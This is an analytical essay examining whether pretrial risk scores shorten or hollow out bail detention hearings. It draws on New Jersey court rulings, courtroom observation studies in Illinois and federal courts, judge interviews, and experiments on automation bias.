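At the detention hearing four days later, the prosecutor called no witnesses and proffered five documents as evidence: the complaint, an affidavit, a preliminary incident report, Ingram's criminal history and the PSA report. The affidavit mostly repeated the legal definitions of the charges. The officer had written "officer observations" in the space for explaining how the police knew the facts.

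Ingram's lawyer objected to the lack of a witness. She had made the same objection at another defendant's hearing and asked the judge to apply it to Ingram's too, so his was not the only hearing held without a witness in the law's first week. She also asked for electronic monitoring, telling the judge that Ingram had a job, lived with his aunt and saw his six-month-old child every day.

The judge ordered detention. He found that the recommendation was prima facie evidence sufficient to overcome the presumption of release, according to the appeals court's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Amed Ingram* (Messano, 2017). He also cited the gun charges, the officers' observations, and Ingram's record and probation status.

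On appeal, Ingram argued that the prosecution needed a live witness to establish probable cause. He did not argue that it needed one to show that he was dangerous or likely to flee. The appeals court used this omission against him, reasoning that because prosecutors could already prove the grounds for detention from documents alone, they should not need a witness to meet the lower standard of probable cause. Messano cited Rule 3:4A(b)(5) as support. Treating the recommendation as evidence therefore helped to justify hearings without witnesses in general, including those where the recommendation was to release the defendant.

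The state Supreme Court agreed in August 2017. In *State v. Amed Ingram*, Chief Justice Rabner (2017) pointed out that the law lets defendants cross-examine witnesses "who appear" but does not require prosecutors to call any. Federal appeals courts had read the similar federal law the same way since the 1980s. The court also said that requiring a live witness at more than 10,000 hearings a year would significantly burden the courts, the police and the lawyers on both sides. In the first half of 2017, prosecutors had asked for detention in 7,824 cases and judges had held 5,548 hearings.

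Judges can still demand testimony if the documents do not satisfy them, and the Supreme Court said the trial judge could have done so here. One of the four charges was possessing a gun with intent to use it unlawfully against someone, and the documents contained almost nothing about Ingram's intent. Within hours of the arrest, the officer had written a three-paragraph account of what he saw, but prosecutors did not disclose it until after the hearing. By the time of the appeal, a grand jury had indicted Ingram, so the lack of information about his intent no longer affected his case.

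The risk score is only partly to blame. Prosecutors in federal courts relied on documents long before the PSA existed, and a defendant with five serious convictions and five missed court dates might well have lost without any score. But New Jersey's rule let the judge use the same record twice, first by counting Ingram's convictions and missed court dates as his history, and then by counting a recommendation calculated largely from them as further proof.

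### Travis and the charge behind the recommendation

Ingram's scores alone were high enough for a "no release" recommendation. Hassan Travis, a 23-year-old from Essex County, received the same recommendation even though he scored 1 out of 6 on both scales, the lowest possible result. He had no convictions, no other pending charges and no missed court dates.

Travis was charged with first-degree robbery. Someone had robbed a man of $25 in Newark and shot at him three times, but missed. Police matched fingerprints on the man's car to Travis, and three months later the man picked him out of a set of photographs. Travis turned himself in and denied any involvement. Under the DMF, a first-degree robbery charge resulted in a recommendation of "no release", whatever the scores.

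The trial judge gave six reasons for detaining him:

- the charges were extremely serious
- the evidence included fingerprints and an identification
- he had local roots, a job and little criminal history, but no family obligations to keep him in the area
- Pretrial Services had recommended against release, which made a prima facie case
- the seriousness of the charges gave him a motive to flee
- the violence of the offence made him a danger to the community

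Four of these reasons come from the robbery charge: its seriousness, the recommendation, the motive to flee and the danger. The recommendation was against release only because the courts had put first-degree robbery on a list of charges that lead to that recommendation. Everything the tool had measured about Travis pointed towards release. A judiciary report that Rabner quotes describes the DMF as "primarily driven by the defendant's charges" and by how much risk the system will tolerate. The recommendation still looks like separate evidence about Travis, because it comes from an office that assesses risk and is printed on the same report as his scores.

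*State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (Sabatino, 2017) describes a 20-year-old charged with attempted sexual assault of a child who scored 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest but received "Release Not Recommended". The one-page report did not explain the recommendation. Defence lawyers said the charge had triggered it automatically. When the appeals judges asked, neither the prosecutor nor the deputy attorney general knew whether that was true.

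The low scores in C.W.'s case were misleading too. The PSA does not count juvenile records, and C.W. had spent years in juvenile detention after an earlier sexual offence. The trial judge mentioned that history only briefly, cited the low scores and released him on conditions. Later the same day, the judge learned that the child lived within 100 feet of him and tightened the conditions. The appeals court sent the case back, partly because it could not tell how much weight the judge had placed on the scores. If the scores did lead the judge to neglect other evidence, that evidence favoured the prosecution.

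### The duty to explain a departure

The appeals court also sent C.W.'s case back because the trial judge had not explained why C.W. should be released despite the recommendation. The law requires judges to explain in writing when they release someone against the advice of Pretrial Services. According to Sabatino, this applies even if a computer produces the advice automatically from the charge.

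This penalizes judges for disagreeing with the recommendation less than it appears to, because every detention order needs written findings and reasons. A judge who receives a "no release" recommendation therefore has to write something whether he follows it or not. Following a recommendation to release saves more work, because it requires no special explanation. If the judge jails the defendant instead, he must give reasons for detention but does not have to say why the recommendation was wrong. One of the committee's failed proposals in 2016 would have required that explanation too.

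A judge who wanted to save paperwork would therefore gain most from following recommendations to release. A judge worried about appeals might behave differently, since C.W.'s case showed that an appeals court could send back a poorly explained release decision.

### What prosecutors asked for

In April 2017, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2017) wrote to the head of the courts' administration asking for changes to the PSA and the DMF. It wanted several firearm charges, and dangerous flight from the police by car, to lead automatically to "no release" regardless of the scores, as would accusations of new crimes while on pretrial release, probation or parole.

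Under the rule then in force, a "no release" recommendation was prima facie evidence for the prosecution. The prosecution was therefore asking the courts to issue more recommendations that would help it meet its burden of proof. By March 2018, the DMF's automatic list included seven weapons offences that were not on the list in the letter. The documents do not establish that the letter caused the change.

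The letter also contains the clearest account of scores preventing hearings. It describes three gun cases in which prosecutors never asked for detention, and says that low scores and recommendations to release had "posed significant practical obstacles". One defendant, Kenneth Price, had a handgun loaded with hollow-point bullets, scored 1 on both scales, and was released on his own recognizance. Prosecutors chose these examples to argue for a change, so they don't show how often this happened. They do show that scores affected whether a hearing took place, in these cases to the defendants' benefit.

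### What Mercedes changed and left alone

The Supreme Court heard Travis's appeal together with that of Jonathan Mercedes, whom a trial judge had ordered released despite two "no release" recommendations. After the argument, Travis pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery, a lesser charge, and was released on conditions until sentencing. That sequence fits the critics' worry that detention leads to quick pleas, but the court did not say why he pleaded. It called his detention "a close call" and did not decide whether it was right.

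In May 2018, the court did rule on Rule 3:4A(b)(5), holding that a recommendation based only on the charge could not justify detention by itself unless the law already presumed detention for that charge. Otherwise, the DMF would in effect have extended that presumption to charges for which the legislature had declined to create it. The court replaced both sentences about recommendations with one that allows judges to consider the factors listed in the law, which include the recommendation, the offence, the weight of the evidence and the defendant's history.

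Prosecutors wanted to keep the prima facie rule for recommendations that came from high scores. The court declined because two rules for the same words on a report would cause confusion. It did not decide whether a high score could ever be enough on its own. Judges must still consider the recommendation and, as Rabner wrote, "may rely heavily on it".

The DMF did not change, so a charge of first-degree robbery still led to a "no release" recommendation. Justice Barry Albin joined the ruling but wrote separately to ask the court to reconsider the DMF. He pointed out that even when a "no release" recommendation rested only on the charge, judges would have to explain why they released the defendant, although the law presumed release.

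Few people already in jail could benefit. Grant (2018) instructed the courts in *Criminal Justice Reform* that a defendant could reopen a detention order only if the judge had relied solely on a recommendation that rested solely on the charge. Orders that clearly gave several reasons did not qualify. Neither Travis's order nor Ingram's would have qualified, although both judges had used the recommendation as prima facie evidence.

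Mercedes's case is the best example in these rulings of a judge correcting a score at a hearing. He was charged over a shooting and over 349 bags of heroin found in a car a month later. In the drug case, the PSA counted the shooting as a pending charge, which adds points on both scales. The trial judge "looked behind the numbers" and noticed that police had arrested Mercedes for both at the same time, so he was not on release for the shooting when the drug crime allegedly took place. The judge said the recommendation would have been to release him without the error. The Supreme Court agreed that the report was wrong and suggested that a mistaken arrest date might have caused the error.

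But the court also sent the case back, because the judge seemed to have given too little weight to nine missed court dates and had questioned an informant's reliability without being asked. The court said that question normally belongs in a later hearing on whether evidence is admissible. So the ruling reduced the weight of the recommendation, but it also discouraged judges from testing some of the prosecution's evidence at the detention hearing.

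### The first year's figures

The ruling in *Mercedes* gives figures for all of 2017. Courts issued warrants against 44,319 defendants, and prosecutors sought to detain 19,366 of them, or 44 percent. The parties withdrew or judges dismissed 5,350 of those motions. Judges held hearings on the other 14,016, granting 8,043 and denying 5,973. Prosecutors lost 42.6 percent of the motions that reached a hearing, and judges ordered detention for about 18 percent of all defendants charged on warrants.

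New Jersey kept holding detention hearings, about 56 every working day, and prosecutors often lost, so the simplest version of the critics' claim, that hearings stopped, is wrong. But the rules and rulings reduced the evidence prosecutors had to present. They let prosecutors proceed without witnesses and, until May 2018, let a recommendation count as enough evidence.

The denials do not show that judges decided independently of the recommendations, though. Suppose that 57 of every 100 hearings involved a "no release" recommendation and the other 43 a recommendation to release. Judges who followed the recommendation every time would produce almost exactly the state's figures. This is plausible because prosecutors did seek detention against recommendations to release. The Attorney General's letter describes three such motions, all of which judges denied. Mercedes and C.W. show that some judges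 also departed from "no release", but we would need the outcomes broken down by recommendation to know how often.

The Supreme Court believed that the prima facie rule had made little difference. Rabner wrote that judges were making sufficient findings "without heavy reliance on the prima facie standard" and that hearings had not taken up much court time. Prosecutors told the court that they routinely offered other evidence. The court may have been right, but it gave no measurements. Nine months earlier, it had also described a judge in Ingram's case as relying "in particular" on the recommendation. The long hearings that the committee feared had not occurred, but it is unclear whether the rule had prevented them.

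Appeals are also a poor guide to ordinary hearings. They involve the cases somebody thought worth fighting, and they record the reasons a judge gave. A judge who decided as soon as he saw "no release" could have listed the same six reasons as the judge in Travis's case. The annual figures also don't show how long a hearing lasted, whether anyone testified or whether the defence had a real chance to challenge the documents.

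### The 2022 law on firearm charges

Four years after *Mercedes*, the legislature brought back the prima facie rule for some firearm cases. A law signed on June 30, 2022, requires Pretrial Services to recommend "no release" for certain gun crimes that carry a mandatory prison term. It also allows judges to treat that recommendation as prima facie evidence once they find probable cause. The Supreme Court changed Rule 3:4A(b)(5) to match by restoring the sentence that says such a recommendation may be sufficient evidence for detention.

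Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, told judges that the law did not create a presumption of detention and that prosecutors still needed clear and convincing evidence. He also told them that no other "no release" recommendation could count as prima facie evidence. The revised DMF that he issued has several routes to the same three words:

| What leads to "no release" | What it rests on | Can it be prima facie evidence? |
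|---|---|---|
| Murder or a possible life sentence | Charge | No, but the law already presumes detention |
| Certain gun crimes, such as possessing a machine gun | Charge | Yes |
| A listed crime, such as first-degree robbery or burglary, plus a firearm charge | Charges | Yes |
| A score of 6 on either scale | Scores | No |
| A flag for violence plus a violent current charge | Flag and charge | No |
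| Other listed charges, such as carjacking or sexual assault | Charge | No |
| Two earlier arrests with charges still pending | Record | No |
| The strictest level of supervision, raised a level because of the charge | Scores and charge | No |

A "no release" recommendation can now count as proof only if the risk score contributes nothing to it. Scoring 6 on both scales leads to a "no release" recommendation, but one with no special weight as evidence. Even a defendant with the lowest scores gets a recommendation with that weight if he faces certain gun charges. Travis's charges included first-degree robbery and two firearm offences, so under the 2022 framework his recommendation could again be prima facie evidence.

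There is a reasonable case for the law. A first robbery at gunpoint may be a better indication of danger than a clean record is of safety, and this time elected legislators made the choice openly, which answers the objection that the courts were adding to the law through a rule. But the judge can already read the charge in the complaint, and a recommendation that repeats it adds no evidence about the defendant.

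The changes also created a natural experiment. New Jersey removed the prima facie rule in May 2018 and restored it on June 30, 2022 for some gun charges but not others, such as carrying a handgun without a permit. A researcher with recordings of hearings from before and after each date could check whether prosecutors offered less evidence when the recommendation counted as proof.

### Rulings since 2022

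In early 2023, a trial judge ordered the release of Ceatta Thomas, a 51-year-old woman with no criminal record. Prosecutors accused her of hitting a neighbour and pointing a loaded gun at two of the neighbour's friends. She had scored 2 for failure to appear and 1 for new arrest, but the gun charges led to a recommendation of "no release". The judge found that the evidence, including a video, was extremely strong and that Thomas posed a high risk of danger, but cited her low scores and ordered her to live with her mother under home detention. She stayed in jail while prosecutors appealed.

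The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Ceatta A. Thomas* (2023) reversed that decision and ordered a new hearing with more evidence. Both sides had agreed that Thomas had mental health problems, and the appeals judges thought the trial court needed an evaluation before it could decide whether release was safe. The trial judge's departure from the recommendation was not the reason for the reversal. The appeals judges also noticed that the written order wrongly stated that the law presumed detention and that Thomas had rebutted the presumption. Grant had warned judges six months earlier that the new law created no such presumption. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind other courts.

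Judges also sometimes detain defendants whom the report recommends releasing. One was Sean Higgins, who scored 1 on both scales and had no flag for violence. In *State of New Jersey v. Sean M. Higgins* (2024), the New Jersey Appellate Division upheld his detention on a standard form with a list of printed reasons. One reason rejects the argument that the prosecution should have called a live witness, and another states that the order does not rest solely on a recommendation based on the charge. Presumably these reasons are printed because the court often hears both arguments. The form has no place to record how long the hearing lasted or whether anyone testified.

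## What observers and judges report about short hearings

To tell whether risk scores shorten bail hearings, we need to know how long hearings last without them. In a federal lawsuit over money bail in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, evidence showed that some hearings lasted only one or two minutes. Officials held them by video link and set bail for minor charges mostly from a schedule of amounts. Using a risk score could not have made these hearings much shorter.

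Evidence can be missing from longer hearings too. Pierre Bergeron, who took part in more than 1,000 cases as an Ohio appeals judge, says in The Bail Project's *When Judges Have Little Time and Less Data* that in bail hearings "most of the time, no evidence is introduced at all". The lawyers argue, but neither side calls witnesses or submits documents. He also describes judges who avoid detention hearings by setting bail at amounts such as two million dollars. Bergeron blames crowded courts and does not mention risk scores. His account is an impression rather than a count. The Bail Project is an advocacy organisation, and an appeals judge sees mainly contested cases.

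### Decisions that rest on one or two facts

Researchers found judges taking mental shortcuts in bail cases long before the PSA existed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review three of these studies. In 1975, Ebbesen and Konecni found that judges claimed to weigh a wide range of facts when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment on bail decisions, Dhami and Ayton found that for 75.5 percent of participants, the rule that best predicted their choices used only two facts. Dhami found the same pattern in 2003 in data from two British courts.

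Psychologists call such rules non-compensatory, because once the deciding fact is present, nothing else can outweigh it. A judge who refuses release whenever the prosecutor opposes it is following such a rule, so the decision will be the same however long the defence lawyer talks about the defendant's job.

A simple rule, such as agreeing with the prosecutor, can predict a judge's decisions even if the judge did not use it. If prosecutors oppose release mainly for people with long records and serious charges, a judge who carefully weighed every fact would often agree with them, so the rule would predict that judge's decisions well too.

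Still, if a judge has only replaced one shortcut with another, following the score instead of the prosecutor, the hearing may be no worse than before. Some defendants would benefit, since scores often favour release when prosecutors do not.

### Federal courts and the unasked question

Siegler, Downing and colleagues (2022), in *Freedom Denied*, describe shortcuts in federal courts that have little to do with prediction. Their team observed more than 600 bail hearings in Massachusetts, Maryland, Utah and southern Florida, followed 343 cases through the whole bail process, and interviewed 48 federal judges and public defenders from 36 districts.

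Federal bail has two steps. At the initial appearance, a prosecutor who wants the defendant jailed until trial must show that the law allows a detention hearing, for example because the charge is on a list in the Bail Reform Act or because there is a serious risk of flight. If no such ground exists, the judge must release the defendant. Otherwise, the second step is the detention hearing.

Prosecutors cited no legal basis for a detention hearing in 81 percent of the initial appearances at which they sought detention. When they failed to cite a valid basis, judges jailed the defendant without questioning the request more than 99 percent of the time. Often a valid basis existed but nobody named it. In 12 percent of all initial appearances at which prosecutors sought detention, however, judges ordered it even though no valid basis existed.

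Judges were no more exacting at the detention hearing. For certain charges, including most federal drug offences, the law presumes detention unless the defendant offers some evidence against it. In 95 percent of the contested hearings where this presumption applied, the judge either found that the defendant had not rebutted it or did not mention whether he had. One judge explained such departures from the statute by saying, "Oh, that's just the way we do it."

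Siegler and colleagues work in a legal clinic that defends people in federal court, and they want judges to detain fewer defendants. But observers have less room to disagree about whether a prosecutor named a legal ground than about whether a hearing felt rushed.

These courts do use risk scores, though. Federal pretrial officers assess defendants with a tool called the PTRA, described in U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment*, and draw on it when they advise the judge. Officers completed only about half of the assessments before the judge's detention decision in 2014, and about three in four in 2018, according to *The Federal Pretrial RAT*, a page by Mapping Pretrial Injustice. Defence lawyers may not see the details of an assessment, because how much officers disclose varies by district, officer and defendant, as the American Bar Association's *Shedding Light* (2021) explains.

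A federal judge may therefore be following a score that nobody mentions in court, and a courtroom observer would have no way of knowing. But the score cannot explain why judges fail to ask at the initial appearance whether the statute permits a detention hearing, because that is a legal question the PTRA does not address.

### Illinois changed its law and kept its scores

Illinois allows a better test because Cook County, which includes Chicago, gave its judges risk scores both before and after a major change in the law. The Pretrial Fairness Act ended money bail across the state on September 18, 2023. A prosecutor who wants someone jailed until trial must now file a petition and prove three things at a detention hearing by clear and convincing evidence. These are that the defendant probably committed a listed serious crime, that he is dangerous or likely to flee on purpose, and that no conditions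 of release would be enough.

In *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin (2024) compared hearings in four counties before and after the law, using the same form both times to record start and end times, arguments and reasons. The first round took place in June 2022. The second ran from September to December 2023 and covered 1,008 hearings in eight counties, 78 percent of them in Cook County.

| | Before the law | After the law |
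|---|---|---|
| Median length of all hearings | 4 to 6 minutes, depending on the county | 4 to 7 minutes |
| Median length of detention hearings | Not reported separately | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Bail decisions announced without reasons | 49 to 88 percent | Rare, and none where detention was at issue |
| Reasons that Cook County judges gave | Most often the risk score, and parole or probation status | More often the facts that the lawyers had raised |

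Some contested detention hearings lasted nearly an hour, which had almost never happened before. Most other hearings stayed short because they dealt only with conditions of release, on which the two sides often agreed.

The courts' work may have grown even though the overall median held steady. Suppose 70 of a court's 100 hearings take four minutes each and the other 30 take 25 minutes each. The median is four minutes, but the court spends 1,030 minutes on hearings, about twice as long as it would if all 100 took five minutes. Supporters of risk scores hoped they would free time for hard cases in roughly this way. Cook County already had scores in 2022, but its hearings were still short until a law required more.

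The old Cook County hearings look much like what Human Rights Watch feared. Prosecutors talked about the charge and the criminal record, and defenders talked about jobs, education and community ties. When judges gave a case-specific reason, it was most often the risk score or the fact that the defendant was on parole or probation. Judges often explained their decisions by a number that neither lawyer had focused on. But the score's prominence among the stated reasons may exaggerate its part in the decisions, because many decisions came with no reason at all and a score is easy to cite when a judge has only a few minutes.

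The change in the law lengthened the argument and made judges explain themselves. Lawyers engaged more with each other's points, and judges responded to them. But Stemen and Griffin saw almost no detention hearing at which anyone called or questioned a witness, although opponents had predicted "mini-trials". Prosecutors proceeded by proffer, much as they do in New Jersey.

The hearings of 2022 and 2023 are hard to compare because the 2023 detention hearings covered only people whom prosecutors petitioned to detain, while the 2022 hearings included everyone, and serious cases may always have taken somewhat longer. The law also changed several things at once, including the standard of proof, the list of charges that allow detention and the duty to give reasons, so it is hard to say which change lengthened the hearings. The observations also come from the first few months, when the new law was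 getting close attention. But in 2024, Capitol News Illinois reported that researchers found detention hearings in urban counties still took considerably longer than before the law, when the median was four minutes.

### Cook County two years on

More recent observations suggest that hearings can become perfunctory again even when the law and the score stay the same. More than 50 volunteers watched detention hearings at Chicago's main criminal courthouse in May and June 2025 for *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). They filled in 464 forms covering 167 hearings. Judges ordered detention in 73.8 percent of them.

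Prosecutors often read out the police report word for word without adding analysis, and judges rarely questioned it. Some of the judges' reasons sounded like set phrases. Volunteers kept hearing that "electronic monitoring keeps track of where you are but not what you're doing", although prosecutors had offered no evidence that the particular defendant would get another gun. About two thirds of the hearings concerned gun possession, and several volunteers thought that the charge alone decided the outcome.

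Volunteers from the same network had been much happier with the hearings in late 2023. They described judges who asked about gaps in the prosecutor's account, and one wrote that a hearing "really was like a mini-trial", referring to the energy of the defence rather than the presence of witnesses. Between the two sets of reports, Cook County elected a new chief prosecutor. From December 2024 she required her staff to seek detention whenever certain charges were present, and later to object on the record when a judge chose electronic monitoring instead. If prosecutors file petitions by category, hearings would be expected to sound more alike. The two groups of volunteers gave impressions of different hearings, so the decline is harder to measure than the change in 2023. But the PSA score is a poor explanation for the decline, because the PSA was in use throughout.

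The scores in these hearings often favoured release. Of the defendants, 30.5 percent scored 1 for failure to appear and 1 or 2 for new arrest, which means they had no pending charge, conviction or missed court date. Judges detained 58.7 percent of this group and put another 21.7 percent on electronic monitoring. Segal and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to take the score into account.

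If judges detained 73.8 percent of defendants overall and 58.7 percent of the lowest scorers, they must have detained about 80 percent of the rest. A gap of about 20 points would be expected if judges gave the score some weight, but it would also appear if they ignored the score and read the criminal record behind it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 58.7 percent figure fits a group of only 46 low scorers, 27 of whom were jailed. The figures also cover only people whom prosecutors had asked to detain. They exclude other low scorers, and the ones they include were probably facing the charges that worried prosecutors most.

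The network behind the project campaigned for the 2023 law, and most of its volunteers had no legal training beyond a 90-minute session. But the network checked their work, and when two volunteers watched the same hearing, they agreed more than 90 percent of the time on every question. The detention rate is also close to the chief judge's figure of 69 percent for felony cases not involving domestic violence since the law began.

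The volunteers saw hearings with little testing of evidence, the kind of procedural failing that critics attribute to scores. But judges who rely on the charge can jail someone with the lowest possible score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar pattern in a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which judges tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge was serious. In such a court, a judge who followed the score blindly would release more people.

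### Twenty-seven judges in four large courts

Observers can hear only the reasons that judges give in court. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those assigned to bail hearings in four large urban counties identified only by region. Esthappan also interviewed 11 pretrial officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of bail court in the Midwestern county. Each county used a different risk tool. The Midwestern county's tool relied on criminal records, and others added facts from interviews, such as drug use, schooling and work.

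People who worked in these courts said that hearings took from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and most often about five minutes. Nobody timed the hearings, but in one session that Esthappan watched, a judge decided six cases within 30 minutes. About five minutes is close to the length of hearings in Illinois before its law changed, and longer than the hearings in Harris County. Courts differ in too many ways for this comparison to be strong evidence, but these figures don't suggest that courts with scores hold unusually short hearings.

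The judges felt rushed. One described receiving the reports "as the case is being called". In three of the counties, a shortage of public defenders left some defendants without a lawyer, so the judge didn't have the facts a lawyer would have supplied. A judge in the Midwestern county, whom Esthappan calls Judge Johnson, had championed the risk tool there partly because it offered neutral guidance in a court that was mainly trying to get through its calendar.

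The best evidence for the shortcut comes from a judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown. He described arriving in court rushed and unprepared, and opening the file to the page with the risk score. He would think "I don't have time to go through all the file", but he would know from the score that the prosecutor was unlikely to ask for detention, which was "one less thing that I have to worry about".

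Judge Brown's account is very close to the critics' argument, but the hearing he describes is likely to end in release, because he expects nobody to ask for detention. He is also describing what he reads beforehand, not refusing to hear a witness. The passage is a little confusing because the published version describes the score as high, in brackets, and a high score would normally make a prosecutor more likely to seek detention. When the score suggests that someone should not go home, Judge Brown said, he reads more to find out what produced it and decides whether he agrees.

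Another judge, called Williams, thought the score was most useful when it was very high or very low, and not much help in the middle. She had doubts about its accuracy because some of the information came from defendants and the criminal history might be incomplete, but she used it when she had little else to go on. Her view fits the earlier calculation about the value of a judge's time, in which scores replaced hearings only at the ends of the scale.

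Judge Garcia said she would readily set the score aside. For example, she would refuse to follow a recommendation for the strictest conditions for a 62-year-old charged with having a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose high score came from a long record. She was just as willing to dismiss a low score when the case involved a gun with an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than usual.

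Months later, Esthappan watched her do this when a public defender argued for release by relying on the client's low score. Judge Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, saying that the charge, which involved an extended magazine, outweighed the score. This is the study's clearest case of a judge cutting an argument short.

Other judges used the score mainly to deflect criticism of their decisions. Judge Hall admitted citing it to justify decisions that a victim opposed, such as releasing someone the victim wanted detained. In the Midwestern county, judges opened their sessions by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they said "despite" the score and gave their own view of the case. Judges mentioned the score often, but the frequency of those mentions is a poor measure of its influence.

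Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to make harsh decisions look legitimate. The claim that they use scores selectively is convincing, but the interviews offer less support for the claim that they do it to justify harshness, because the judges who described leaning on the score were mostly talking about releasing people. Judge Miller, for instance, said to follow the tool when planning to release someone on a promise to return, because it would be more accurate than "your gut". When judges in these accounts were harsh, they had usually ignored a low score. The score may still make harshness easier because it lets the session seem scientific, but that is a subtler effect than replacing a hearing.

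In the interviews, judges in the Southern counties were the most sceptical of the four groups about risk scores, even though they had reason to welcome any protection from blame that scores offered. Like the Western judges, they have to win re-election, and they spoke of not wanting to end up in the local newspaper. They were apparently sceptical because they hardly knew the officers who prepared the scores. The Southern group had only eight judges, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a judge's trust in the people behind a score may matter as much as the number of cases on the calendar.

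### Agreeing with the tool and deferring to it

Esthappan also cites a national survey of a much larger group of judges by DeMichele and colleagues (2019). In it, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 percent said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. The second figure may reflect deference, since some judges apparently follow the recommendations fairly often even though they don't often agree with the scores.

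Judges may agree with a recommendation without relying on the score. Because recommendations also reflect the charge, a judge could distrust the score and still find the recommendation sensible. Many bail cases are also easy. Almost any judge would release someone with no record who is accused of shoplifting, even without seeing the tool's recommendation. In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who received the PSA followed it about 70 percent of the time, but that figure also needs to be compared with the decisions of judges who did not receive it. In later interviews, DeMichele and colleagues found that judges valued the scores, worried about their accuracy and used them case by case.

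Asking judges to think aloud while deciding a case gives more detail than a survey. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) did this with eight judges in two states that use the PSA. They built realistic cases from an Iowa county's records and gave each judge the charge, the risk factors, the scores and a recommendation. After the judge decided, the researchers added an explanation of how the recommendation would change if one fact were different, for example if the defendant had missed one fewer court date.

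The explanations used imaginary changes to show judges how sensitive the tool was, but all eight judges at first mistook the changes for real ones. When the researchers corrected them, the judges stopped paying attention to the changes. The explanations didn't change any judge's decision, which is discouraging for courts that hope a better-explained score will prompt judges to ask more at the hearing. One judge did see a use for the explanations, and might ask the lawyers in court about a missed court date if it was driving the recommendation.

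The judges' comments from before they saw the explanations matter more here. Several played down the score. One claimed to have "pretty much disregarded" it, and another said of the recommendations, "I never look at these." A third told the researchers that in sexual offence cases, a defendant whom the PSA recommended releasing would probably stay in jail on a high bail. That judge was describing a way to avoid the detention hearing even though the score favoured release.

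But one judge who claimed to rely mostly on the facts of the case also described a shortcut. For the lowest recommendation, this judge would "cut to the one", and would do the same with a six because the defendant would have plenty of risk factors. The judge would go back and look at those factors individually only for a three, four or five. This goes further than Judge Brown's example because it covers the most restrictive recommendation as well as the most lenient. It also shows why a judge's summary of his or her own habits is hard to rely on, since within about an hour the same person gave one account in which the score hardly mattered and another in which it determined how much of the report to read.

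Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges may have reasons to play down a tool that seems to threaten their independence, and that people are generally bad at describing how they think. Judges might also behave differently when a real person's liberty depends on their answer. The task involved no lawyers, witnesses or hearing, so it can show which parts of a sheet a judge reads but not whether the judge would let a lawyer speak longer.

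Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not show judges using scores as mental shortcuts. They base this on studies of decisions, which find small effects. Such studies might not detect the behavior of the two judges who described skipping the file or the risk factors, because a judge can read less and still reach the decision he would have reached anyway.

Interviews are a good way to uncover habits like these, and observation is a good way to see what a courtroom's routine leaves out. Neither shows what Judge Brown would have done if he had been just as rushed but had no risk score in the file. He might have read the file, or he might have glanced at the charge or waited to hear what the prosecutor wanted, as the judges in the 1975 study seem to have done.

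One of the eight judges followed the PSA for an unusual reason. The judge believed that the court was running something like a pilot programme and said, "I've been asked to defer to the PSA." This judge often accepted conditions that seemed demanding for the defendant. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered it differently. The trainers had told judges that the decision remained theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. The judge took this as an instruction to defer, although no court rule required it, and did not attribute the deference to a crowded calendar. A comparison of the judge's decisions with the recommendations would have shown that they usually agreed, but would not have revealed the judge's reason for following them.

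## Laboratory experiments on following automated advice

Unlike interviews and courtroom observation, laboratory experiments let researchers show the same case to one group with a score and to another without it, and deliberately put a mistake in the advice to count how many people follow it.

### Three measures of reliance

Researchers use three main measures of how much people rely on advice:

- the agreement rate, which is the share of all final decisions that match the advice
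- the switching rate, which is how often people who first disagreed with the advice change their answer to match it
- the over-reliance rate, which is how often people follow wrong advice when other available information shows that it is wrong

Suppose three judges each decide the same 100 invented cases. For each case, they read the file and decide, then see a recommendation and decide again. In 10 of the cases, the recommendation is wrong and a document in the file shows why, such as a hospital letter explaining a missed court date.

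| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision matched the recommendation | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| First decision differed | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Switched to the recommendation | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Final agreement rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Switching rate | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong recommendations matched at first | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Wrong recommendations followed in the end | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

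All three judges' final decisions match the recommendation in 70 cases. Judge A would have made the same decisions if the sheet had been blank. Judge B gave up six correct decisions that the file supported, which is automation bias. Judge C switched as often as Judge B, but only when the recommendation was right, so the advice improved her decisions. Because all three have the same agreement rate, and B and C have the same switching rate, neither measure can be used to distinguish B's automation bias from C's improvement.

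Agreement can also be high by chance. If a sheet recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants, and a judge who never looks at it releases 80 of them at random, the judge's decisions will match the recommendations in about 68 cases. That is close to the 70 percent agreement in the Dane County trial.

The over-reliance rate is hard to measure in bail cases because a forecast can turn out wrong even if no one made a mistake. If a tool rates a defendant as low risk and police arrest him a month later, there may have been no sign in his file that this would happen. The main bail experiments count a forecast as an error whenever the outcome proves it wrong, so they measure influence and accuracy but not automation bias.

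### Predictions with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percent, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial. The profiles gave each defendant's age, race, gender, type of offence and record. Some participants also saw a risk score, which Green and Chen had built to resemble the ones courts use. Participants earned more for more accurate estimates.

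Nobody gave an answer before seeing the score, so Green and Chen compared the two groups' average estimates for the same defendant. They defined the score's influence as

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

where *c* is the average estimate without the score, *t* is the average with it, and *r* is the score itself. If people without the score estimate 40 percent, the score is 20 percent, and people who see it estimate 28 percent, the influence is 0.6. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

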